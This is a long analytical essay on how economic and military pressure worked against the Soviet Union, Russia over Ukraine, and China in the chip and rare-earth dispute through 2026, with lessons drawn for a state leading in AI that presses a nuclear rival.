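In his 1994 book *Victory*, Peter Schweizer argued that Reagan and CIA director William Casey ran a coordinated secret campaign to break the Soviet economy. He wrote that it combined technology controls, SDI, support for Solidarity, arms for the Afghan guerrillas and an effort to get Saudi Arabia to push down the price of oil. He relied heavily on interviews with American officials, who had reason to take credit.

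The oil claim is the weakest part of the argument. Saudi Arabia had cut its output by about three-quarters since 1980 to prop up prices, and it had its own reasons to win back customers. In April 1986, with prices collapsing, Vice President Bush went to Saudi Arabia and spoke of the need for stable prices, because American oil producers were suffering too.

The timing of Soviet concessions also fits Schweizer's argument poorly. American pressure was strongest from 1981 to 1986, when the Soviet Union was still fighting in Afghanistan and holding on to Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union made its major concessions in 1987–89, after American military spending had leveled off and the two governments were negotiating seriously. The pressure may have had a delayed effect, but the arrival of a new Soviet leader in 1985 fits the dates at least as well.

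Brooks and Wohlforth make a more careful case that doesn't depend on Reagan having had a plan. They argue that competing with a richer and more advanced coalition had become too expensive, and that Soviet leaders of all kinds could see this. They test the argument by looking at hard-liners who rejected the new ideas. If those ideas had caused the retreat, these officials should have wanted a very different policy. Yet Dmitry Yazov, the defense minister who joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, later said the country had "simply lacked the power" to oppose NATO. Igor Belousov, who oversaw the arms industry, argued that Moscow could accept a two-to-one disadvantage in an arms treaty.

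This is good evidence, because men who blamed Gorbachev for losing the Soviet Union had a strong motive to say that it could have continued the Cold War. But much of it dates from after the collapse. Soviet officials also rarely defied a general secretary, so their going along with Gorbachev's retreat doesn't show that they would have chosen it.

The political scientist Archie Brown argues in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) that nobody else with a chance of becoming leader in 1985 would have done what Gorbachev did. In his view, the crisis was more a result of political reform than its cause. The historian Stephen Kotkin, in *Armageddon Averted* (2001), describes a country that was stagnant but stable and could have survived for years if its leaders had not tried to humanize socialism. English's *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) stresses the "new thinkers" around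 Gorbachev, who wanted to join the West out of conviction as well as to save money. The example of North Korea supports their argument, since it didn't retrench even though it was far poorer than the Soviet Union and probably carried a heavier military burden.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. English accepts that economic decline was necessary for reform to begin, and that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with skeptics. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth say they never thought decline made retreat inevitable, only the most likely response. They also allow that ideas may explain many of the particular decisions. The two camps still disagree about how likely another Soviet leader would have been to retreat, and neither gives a numerical estimate.

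Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, thinks much of the answer depends on whether the Soviet Union would have invaded Poland in 1981 if that had been the only way to keep the Communists in power. The Politburo's record of December 10, 1981 suggests it would not. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that Moscow would not send troops "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". One reason he gave was the prospect of very burdensome Western sanctions. If he meant it, fear of economic punishment was restraining Soviet leaders more than three years before Gorbachev took over, which is better evidence that Western pressure had an effect than anything in Schweizer's account of oil prices.

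The historian Mark Kramer, who published much of this material in English, considers Andropov's remark an anomaly. Nobody had to act on it, because the Polish army imposed martial law three days later.

Other records could narrow the dispute. Soviet military planning papers from 1985–89 would show whether cuts followed American programs or shortages at home. Records of private discussions in 1985 and 1986 could show whether Gorbachev had ruled out force in Eastern Europe before money became desperately short. If he had, the case that he acted from conviction would be much stronger.

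### Why Moscow gave up Eastern Europe

Moscow had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep Communist governments in line. By the 1980s its Eastern European allies had become expensive to support. The Soviet Union sent them oil and raw materials it could have sold for hard currency, and got back goods that were mostly too shoddy to sell in the West. After the Polish crisis it also provided large subsidized loans. Eastern Europe's average growth fell from 3.2 percent a year in the 1970s to 0.9 percent in 1981–85, so the burden was unlikely to shrink.

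In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, and he renounced force as a tool of foreign policy, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *National Security Directive 23*. He doesn't seem to have expected to lose all of Eastern Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth think he would gladly have kept it if its citizens hadn't overthrown their governments, but that Moscow had become less willing to bear the burden of holding it.

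The case that Gorbachev's convictions mattered seems strongest for his decision to hold back his troops in 1989, which cost alone doesn't explain. Hundreds of thousands of them were already stationed in Eastern Europe. In June of that year, China's leaders used the army against protesters in Beijing and put up with Western sanctions afterward. A different Soviet leader might also have used force, at least in East Germany.

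Nuclear threats would have been of little use to Gorbachev. Hungarian officials opened their border with Austria, Polish voters rejected Communist candidates, and East Germans protested in the streets. No Western government had issued an ultimatum that Moscow could answer by raising the risk of war.

The Soviet nuclear arsenal may even have made the retreat from Eastern Europe easier. Moscow had valued the region partly as a buffer against invasion, and a country that can destroy any invader needs a buffer less. Brooks and Wohlforth say that nuclear weapons gave Soviet leaders a margin of safety, while Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, wants to make the nuclear revolution central to the explanation. But the arsenal can't explain the timing of the retreat, since the Soviet Union also had plenty of missiles when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

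Western governments also offered rewards. In 1990 West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks toward moving and housing the departing Soviet troops, and to lend another 3 billion interest-free.

### The Able Archer scare

The pressure may have brought the superpowers closer to war in 1983. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was about to deploy American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. In early November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. That year they used new message formats and simulated raising forces through the stages of alert.

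The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, argues that the Soviet military was genuinely afraid. It relies mainly on the account of Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe during the exercise. He wrote in 1989 that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had advised against raising the American alert level in response, and wondered what would have happened if the United States had raised it. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the exercise might have put relations "on a hair trigger".

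The historian Simon Miles rejects this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on Warsaw Pact archives. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew the exercise's script and described it calmly. RYaN, the Soviet bloc's program for detecting a surprise attack, was still under development. The Soviet alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise turned to nuclear use, when frightened leaders would have kept it going. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting over the airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed domestic business.

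Miles is convincing about the top leadership, though the KGB's archives remain largely closed. His evidence doesn't resolve Perroots's worry that one side's alert might set off the other's, which could happen without anyone in the Politburo planning a first strike. In 2025 the State Department removed Perroots's memo from its official history of the period, after a court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original.

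Reagan became more cautious after the exercise. A week later he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that Washington should tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow.

### What may not happen again

Western pressure lasted more than forty years. Soviet growth began to slow around 1960, and Soviet leaders were worrying about relative decline by 1980 but made large unilateral concessions only in 1988. They had years to get used to a smaller role. If an AI leader pulled ahead in three or four years, a rival's leaders would have far less time to adjust and might be more tempted to take risks while they still could.

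The Soviet economy was also unusually closed, so the West could deny it technology at little economic cost. Western countries lost few customers and relied on the Soviet Union for little besides gas. Even so, the gas pipeline split the alliance. China trades far more with the rest of the world and can retaliate against technology controls, as its dispute with the United States over chips has shown. It also doesn't support a ring of costly client states that it could abandon to save money.

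A future rival may not have a leader like Gorbachev either. In August 1991 several of his senior officials, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, tried to remove him. Some of them had admitted that the Soviet Union could not afford its old foreign policy, but they were prepared to use troops to hold the country together.

Gorbachev could also retreat without fearing invasion, because the Soviet Union still had its nuclear submarines and missiles. SDI never came close to neutralizing them. An AI leader that threatened a rival's second-strike capability while squeezing its economy would deny that rival the security that made retreat bearable for Moscow.

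## Ukraine since 2022: sanctions and arms aid under nuclear threats

Unlike Gorbachev, who gave up Eastern Europe without a fight, Vladimir Putin has been fighting since February 24, 2022 to regain control of Ukraine, which he called "a matter of life and death" for Russia on the morning he invaded. A coalition with more than twenty times Russia's economic output responded by arming Ukraine and sanctioning Russia. The war tests how far a rich coalition can press a nuclear state over something its leader called vital. The test is imperfect because the coalition was mainly helping a third country defend its own land, which threatens Russia less than an attack on Russia would.

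As the invasion began, Putin warned that any country standing in his way would face "consequences such as they have never seen in their history". Stein (2023), in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, calls this a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special regime of combat duty", which meant extra staff at their command posts. He cited Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO leaders as his reasons. Russia's published policy has never listed sanctions as grounds for nuclear use, so this was an unusually direct attempt to link the two, but the coalition kept adding sanctions.

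### The red lines, step by step

President Biden said American troops would not fight Russia unless it attacked the United States or its allies, and that he would not try to overthrow Putin or help Ukraine strike beyond its borders. He refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine because American and Russian pilots might have shot at each other. Within those limits, the United States and its allies sent Ukraine steadily more powerful weapons.

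| Western step | Russian warning beforehand | What Russia did afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy artillery, April 2022 | A diplomatic note warned of "unpredictable consequences" | Kept fighting inside Ukraine |
| HIMARS, a mobile rocket launcher, June 2022 | Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov warned against weapons able to hit Russia | Threatened new targets and bombed Kyiv |
| Western tanks, January 2023 | The speaker of parliament warned of a "global catastrophe" | Suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons |
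| F-16 fighters, approved May 2023, delivered by August 2024 | Lavrov said Russia would treat them as a nuclear threat | Attacked Ukrainian airfields |
| Limited strikes across the border with US weapons, May 2024 | Putin warned of "serious consequences" | Threatened to arm the West's opponents |
| Strikes deeper into Russia with US missiles, November 2024 | Putin said this would put NATO countries at war with Russia | Revised its nuclear policy and fired a new missile at Ukraine |

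Russia didn't openly attack a NATO country or use a nuclear weapon after any of these steps. But in March 2023 it announced that it would station tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, in Belarus. Western governments also blame it for arson and sabotage in Europe.

Russia's warnings seem to have slowed some arms deliveries. In September 2022 Moscow called longer-range American missiles a "red line", according to CSIS's *The Long Shadow*. The United States sent its first ATACMS, a missile fired from the same launchers as HIMARS rockets, more than a year later, and chose a version with a range of about 100 miles. It sent the 190-mile version in the spring of 2024 but did not let Ukraine fire it deep into Russia until November.

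Putin's threats before that last step were his most elaborate. He announced the coming revision, including its language on joint attacks, while Washington was still considering Ukraine's request (Liang and Mutalov 2024, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*). Kimball reports that after Ukraine fired the missiles, Russia launched an experimental missile, which it called the Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro on November 21. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one did not. The Kremlin said it had notified Washington half an hour before the launch. Russia was trying to frighten Western governments while making sure they didn't mistake the launch for a nuclear attack.

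### The fear of nuclear use in autumn 2022

The most dangerous period probably came much earlier, when Russia was losing ground. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv in the northeast and began closing in on Kherson in the south. On September 21 Putin said he would use every means available to defend Russia, and added, "This is not a bluff." Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the phrase made him less believable, because many Western analysts remarked that only habitual bluffers need to say it. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, to be part of Russia.

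American officials still feared that Putin might use nuclear weapons. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that US intelligence saw a 50 percent chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. Sciutto's *US prepared 'rigorously' for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* cites officials who said the government had begun "preparing rigorously" for such a strike. According to Stein, US intelligence had also overheard senior Russian commanders discussing when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon. Putin reportedly took no part in the discussions.

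American officials tried to reduce the uncertainty. In a long telephone call, the top American and Russian generals discussed when Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the Russian general, Valery Gerasimov, stayed close to the narrow conditions in Russia's published policy. The CIA's director warned his Russian counterpart of serious consequences. Other officials indicated informally that the United States would respond to a tactical nuclear strike with conventional force. After Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material, international inspectors investigated and found no evidence of one.

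In November Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson, a regional capital it had annexed six weeks earlier, before Ukraine could surround them. It did not use nuclear weapons. Evidently a state can annex land and still not risk nuclear war to keep it. But the 50 percent estimate was for a trapped army, and these troops escaped, so we can't tell whether the estimate was too high.

### Kursk and the bombers

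On August 6, 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and within weeks Ukraine claimed to hold about 500 square miles. No foreign army had occupied Russian soil since the Second World War. The Kremlin played down the invasion by calling its response a counterterrorism operation. Russia took until the following spring to push most of the Ukrainians out, with the help of thousands of North Korean soldiers.

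On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear forces. Its agents drove trucks close to several airbases, one more than 2,500 miles from Ukraine, and launched 117 drones from the trucks. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly half of those destroyed. Russia responded with heavy conventional bombardments of Ukrainian cities.

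This attack came closer than the Kursk incursion to meeting Russia's stated conditions for nuclear use, which cover attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response. But Russia relies mainly on submarines and land-based missiles to retaliate, and it still had them. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia didn't have to fear that the drones were the start of a nuclear first strike. Russia would have much more reason to fear one if an AI leader with its own nuclear weapons destroyed the same bombers.

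### Two readings of the record

Many people conclude that Russia's red lines were bluffs. The Day's *Biden shows growing appetite to cross Putin's red lines* reports that American officials had grown bolder by mid-2023 because Putin had not carried out his threats to punish the West. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, made the same point a year later, when Putin responded only with words to the first strikes across the border. In *The Failure of 'Escalation Management'*, a Kyiv think tank paper, Solodkyy (2024) argues that Western fears of escalation deepened and prolonged the war. Ukraine began its 2023 counteroffensive without F-16s or ATACMS, after Russia had spent months laying minefields and digging trenches.

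Stein thinks caution helped keep the war limited. In what she calls "learning by doing", American officials sent one new kind of weapon, waited to see how Russia reacted, and sent the next if Russia only complained. Ukraine helped by promising not to fire Western weapons into Russia, though the allies later released it from that promise. The coalition's salami tactics worked against a nuclear state. By February 2023, much of what Washington had ruled out a year earlier was on its way or promised.

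Stein concludes that the Russian threats failed to stop the aid but limited what the coalition sent and how quickly. She acknowledges that this conclusion rests partly on her conversations with officials, because nobody can know what Washington would have sent if Russia had made no threats. Training, shortages and disputes among allies also delayed the aid.

Allison (2025), in *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, similarly finds that nuclear intimidation had some success in holding back military aid, but thinks the United States was overcautious from early 2023. Echevarria (2025), in *Weaponizing Risk*, argues that by managing the danger responsibly, NATO's leaders made it easier for Russia to deter them. He also thinks Russia had stronger interests in Ukraine than NATO did, as we would expect from the balance of nerves.

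Nuclear weapons were likely to go unused under both readings, so the fact that they did is only weak evidence for one over the other. In an invented example, an observer in early 2022 thinks it equally likely that the six Western steps each carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear use or that they each carried a 10 percent chance. All six steps would pass without nuclear use about 94 percent of the time if the lower figure is right, and about 53 percent of the time if the higher one is. After seeing all six pass, the observer should put the probability of the lower figure at only about 64 percent, which is far from proof that the threats were empty.

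We don't know how Russia would have responded to the steps the coalition avoided. The coalition never enforced a no-fly zone or sent troops to fight. In October 2025 President Trump declined to give Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can reach well beyond Moscow, after Putin warned that they would bring a new stage of escalation. Of the positions on offer, Allison's seems the most reasonable to me: caution made sense in 2022, when nobody knew how Russia would react and its army was close to a rout, but less sense once the coalition had crossed several supposed red lines.

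### Four kinds of sanctions

The Biden administration hoped to deter the invasion by threatening the most severe sanctions ever imposed on a large economy. The threat failed, and the coalition then had to carry it out.

The coalition's first major measure, in late February 2022, was to freeze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's roughly $640 billion in reserves, to keep Moscow from using them to support the ruble and pay for the war. The ruble lost about a third of its value within two weeks. Russia couldn't evade the freeze directly, but it supported the ruble by more than doubling interest rates, restricting the movement of money abroad and making exporters sell most of their foreign earnings for rubles. High energy prices also helped Russia earn over $220 billion more abroad in 2022 than it spent there, and by summer the ruble was stronger than before the invasion.

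The oil price cap, which took effect in December 2022, was meant to cut Russia's income without taking its oil off the world market. Western companies could ship or insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas fell by 24 percent in 2023, but the cap explains only part of the drop because world prices also fell. Russia got around the cap with a "shadow fleet" of aging tankers with obscure owners and no Western insurance. By 2024 these ships carried most of its seaborne crude, largely to India and China. The European Union has since lowered its own cap, to $44.10 in February 2026.

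Export controls were meant to keep Russia's arms industry from getting chips, machine tools and other goods. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and their colleagues found that Russia's imports of goods needed for weapons were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the controls. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates resold Western-brand parts, and Chinese factories supplied substitutes. But Russia paid heavily. Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other customers, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute.

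Secondary sanctions are meant to close such routes by punishing companies in third countries that deal with the target. In December 2023 Biden threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in early 2024, and many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments. Russian importers turned to small regional banks with no American business, hired middlemen, and sometimes used barter or cryptocurrency.

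In October 2025 Trump sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, which put their foreign customers at risk of penalties too. By December Russia's main export crude was selling for less than $40 a barrel, while the world benchmark was above $60. But in March 2026, after war with Iran disrupted Gulf oil exports, the US Treasury temporarily let buyers take Russian cargoes already at sea. The US eased the pressure on Russia because it feared expensive oil, much as it had ended Reagan's pipeline sanctions because its allies objected.

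Russia also retaliated economically by cutting off most of its pipeline gas to Europe in 2022, and European gas prices briefly rose to more than ten times their normal level. Russia could use this leverage only once, because European countries found other suppliers. Its share of the EU's gas imports fell from about 45 percent in 2021 to under 20 percent in 2024.

### Weakening Russia and changing its policy

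The sanctions have made Russia poorer than it would have been, but by less than many people expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by less than 2 percent, then grew by around 4 percent in each of the next two years as the government spent heavily on arms production. The US Treasury, which had an interest in showing that the sanctions worked, estimated in late 2023 that the economy was about 5 percent smaller than forecasters had predicted before the war.

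The strain on Russia's economy became more visible later. The central bank kept its main interest rate at 21 percent from October 2024 to June 2025 to fight inflation. In 2025, growth fell to about 1 percent, oil and gas revenue dropped by another 24 percent, and the government raised value-added tax. The war caused much of this by drawing workers into the army and the arms factories, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from sanctions.

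There is far less sign that sanctions changed what Russia wants, and they have so far failed as compellence. In November 2026 Russia was still demanding the part of Ukraine's Donetsk region that it had failed to capture (Zoria, 2026, *Day one in Abu Dhabi*). Ukraine considers this demand unacceptable. Export controls can still be worth having if they make each missile more expensive or less accurate, because denial doesn't depend on Putin changing his mind.

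### How often sanctions work

That failure is fairly typical. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg, is the best-known count and covers 204 episodes since 1914. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. By that test, sanctions worked 34 percent of the time.

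| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| A change of government or democratization | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening the target's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, a success rate of under 5 percent. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were too unclear to judge.

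Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions worked without force, while she and her colleagues were asking whether sanctions had helped. Pape's question is more relevant to an AI leader facing a nuclear rival, because the leader can't safely follow failed sanctions with an invasion. But his standard is less useful for judging denial, since it counts concessions and ignores any damage to the target's army.

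Daniel Drezner and other scholars have pointed out that many targets give in at the threat stage, so both counts, like the record of nuclear crises, probably understate what pressure achieves. Putin invaded despite a public and specific threat, so Russia was always likely to be one of the stubborn cases.

### The position in December 2026

The war continues. Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on November 10–11, 2026, and agreed in principle on a large prisoner exchange, but territory remained the main obstacle (Meduza, *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement*, 2026). *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that Western and Ukrainian officials met on December 4 to prepare for more talks. They had no date for the next round, and Russia was attacking Kyiv daily.

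Russian officials also continue to make nuclear threats. On November 23 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, claimed that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. He added that Russia also weighs whether its response would be proportionate (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). The week before, Putin had joined Trump and Xi Jinping in declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war. Later that month a Russian diplomat accused NATO of rehearsing a blockade of Kaliningrad and called this a direct path to nuclear war (Lemon, *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO*).

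If NATO and Ukraine have crossed the threshold and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, its next warning should be harder to believe. The Russian commentator Oleg Yanovsky disputes this in *Красные линии и новые угрозы* ("Red Lines and New Threats", 2026). He argues that deterrence would be in crisis only if NATO became sure that Moscow would hold back even under a grave enough threat, and he thinks Ukraine's strikes don't show that. The threats may also still earn Putin some goodwill. In November the American envoy Jared Kushner praised him for not using nuclear weapons and said Putin had assured negotiators that he didn't intend to.

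The coalition can still offer to lift sanctions as part of a settlement. Its strongest leverage may be the frozen reserves, about two-thirds of which are in the European Union. Until December 2025 the EU had to renew that freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so a single member could have released the money. The EU then made the freeze indefinite, and Moscow can no longer hope to get the reserves back by winning over one government.

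## US chip controls and Chinese rare earths, 2022-2026

Chinese factories helped Russia replace many of the Western parts it could no longer buy, but China has no other supplier for the most advanced AI chips. The United States, in turn, has no quick replacement for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Since October 2022, each government has used the other's dependence against it. The dispute is the closest real case to an AI leader pressing a nuclear rival, since the United States leads in AI and China, according to the Pentagon, had more than 600 nuclear warheads by 2024.

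### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the standard account of this kind of pressure in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They pointed out that networks for money, data and goods tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. As a result, trade makes countries depend on one another less evenly than many economists had expected.

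"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 paper by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes two powers a state gains from legal authority over a network's hub. The state can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). A chokepoint is a good, service or network that others need and that one state can cut off. The paper's best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iran's main banks.

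A state can use a hub on its territory only if it has the laws and officials to do so. The United States has had both for decades. China passed its first comprehensive export control law only in 2020, and it has since copied several American methods.

A chokepoint also loses value when a state uses it. Once the state cuts off one customer, every customer has a reason to look for another supplier, so the leverage lasts only until someone builds a replacement.

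### How the chip chokepoint works

Each stage of making an advanced AI chip depends on a handful of companies. Engineers lay out the chip's tens of billions of transistors with design software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which all do much of their work in the United States.

A lithography machine then prints the pattern onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories can partly make up for this by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, but that method is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used it to make the processor in a phone that Huawei released in 2023.

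TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to keep the processors from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory.

Most of these companies aren't American, but the US restricts their sales through the foreign direct product rule, which can require an American license for goods made abroad with American tools or software. The rule covers nearly every advanced chip factory, because nearly all use some American equipment. CoCom, by contrast, had left enforcement to each member.

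### How the rare-earth chokepoint works

Rare earths are 17 metals that are not especially rare. Many countries have deposits, but the metals occur mixed together and are so chemically similar that a refinery may need hundreds of tanks of solvent to separate them. The work is dirty and not very profitable, and most other countries let China take it over starting in the 1990s.

The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60 percent of the world's rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the permanent magnets that contain them. Small amounts of two rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, keep a magnet working when it gets hot. Car makers need these heat-resistant magnets for electric motors, and arms makers need them for missiles and fighter aircraft.

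The rare earth trade is worth only a few billion dollars a year, but a cutoff can stop the production of goods worth far more. It also does damage faster than chip controls, because a car plant without magnets may have to close within weeks, while a country that can't buy new AI chips still has its old ones and falls behind over several years.

### Tighter controls, 2022–24

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on AI chips.

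| Date | New American controls | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Licenses for chips above set limits on computing speed and on the speed of links between chips, for advanced chipmaking equipment, and for Americans working at advanced Chinese factories | Complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| October 17, 2023 | A stricter test of computing power, without the link-speed limit | Licenses for some graphite exports |
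| December 2, 2024 | Licenses for high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, 140 companies added to a blacklist | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |

The United States tightened its chip controls in 2023 partly in response to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia sold China the H800, which computed as fast as its best chip but had slower connections to other chips. The 2023 rules banned the H800, and Nvidia then released the much weaker H20. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, after months of American persuasion.

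In January 2025, as Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule.

### The tariff spiral of 2025

President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points in February 2025 and by another 10 in March, citing China's role in the fentanyl trade. In April he added a "reciprocal" tariff. China matched it, Trump raised his, and within about a week the new American tariffs had reached 145 percent and the Chinese ones 125 percent. At those rates most trade between the two countries would have stopped.

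On April 4 China also began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Officials issued licenses slowly. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it had run short of magnets.

The two governments met in Geneva in May and cut the new American tariffs to 30 percent and the Chinese ones to 10 percent. China's magnet exports were still slow, so Washington stopped sales of chip design software and aircraft engine parts to China. In June they agreed in London that China would speed up export licenses and the United States would lift those bans.

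In July the administration also reversed the ban on the H20 that it had imposed in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the administration had put the chip "in the trade deal with the magnets".

### October 2025

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign companies that need a license to buy American goods. It used to restrict only the companies it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary. On September 29, 2025, the department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, including thousands in China.

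Ten days later China announced its broadest controls yet. It added five more rare earths to its list. From December 1, foreign companies would also need a Chinese license to export goods to third countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. China would generally refuse licenses for sales to foreign armed forces and decide case by case on materials for making advanced chips. The license requirement was China's version of the US foreign direct product rule. As written, it could have required a Dutch or Taiwanese company to get Beijing's permission to sell to an American one.

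Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and controls on "any and all critical software". On October 30 he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to a one-year truce.

| The United States agreed to | China agreed to |
|---|---|
| Suspend the Affiliates Rule | Suspend the October export controls |
| Halve the 20 percent fentanyl tariff | Act against exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl |
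| Suspend new port fees on Chinese ships | Suspend its own port fees on American ships |
| Extend the pause on higher tariffs | Buy 25 million metric tons of soybeans a year through 2028 |

China gave up less than the table suggests. Most of its October controls had yet to take effect, so it was withdrawing a threat, while the US Affiliates Rule was already in force. China also kept its April licensing system, and the soybean purchases it promised were roughly what it had bought before the trade war.

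The dates make it likely that Chinese pressure was the main cause of the suspension. Washington had said the Affiliates Rule would close a loophole, and that loophole had not narrowed between September and November. Other motives may also have contributed, since American exporters disliked having to trace every customer's ownership and Trump wanted a successful summit and soybean sales. But these motives already existed on September 29, when he let the rule go ahead.

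Washington also lacked a good counterthreat. Trump had already tried tariffs above 100 percent in April and dropped them within five weeks. Tighter chip controls would have hurt China eventually, but American factories would have run out of magnets first.

The suspension left the controls on the best chips and on EUV machines in place. Trump said he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced line of chips. China had forced the AI leader to suspend its newest measure, and had done so without raising the risk of war.

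### The truce under strain, 2026

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip far more powerful than the H20, if the US government got 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department made this official in January 2026. Chinese officials, who wanted companies to buy domestic chips, at first delayed many purchases.

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for his tariffs did not authorize them. The ruling struck down both the fentanyl tariff and the "reciprocal" tariff on China. Trump turned to other trade laws, but these either require long investigations or limit the size and duration of the tariff. He could no longer threaten to double the price of Chinese goods by the following month, which left export controls as his fastest way to put economic pressure on China.

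Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and reaffirmed the truce. Soon afterward the Pentagon added leading Chinese technology companies to its list of businesses with military links. On June 22 China put 10 American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement, as Seth reports in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*. China's exporters cannot sell the 10 companies dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), the ban also stops anyone abroad from passing such goods from China on to those companies.

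Two of the 10 were MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and USA Rare Earth. The United States is counting on both to replace Chinese supplies, so China was using its control of rare-earth supplies to slow the construction of an alternative. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) presents the move as measured.

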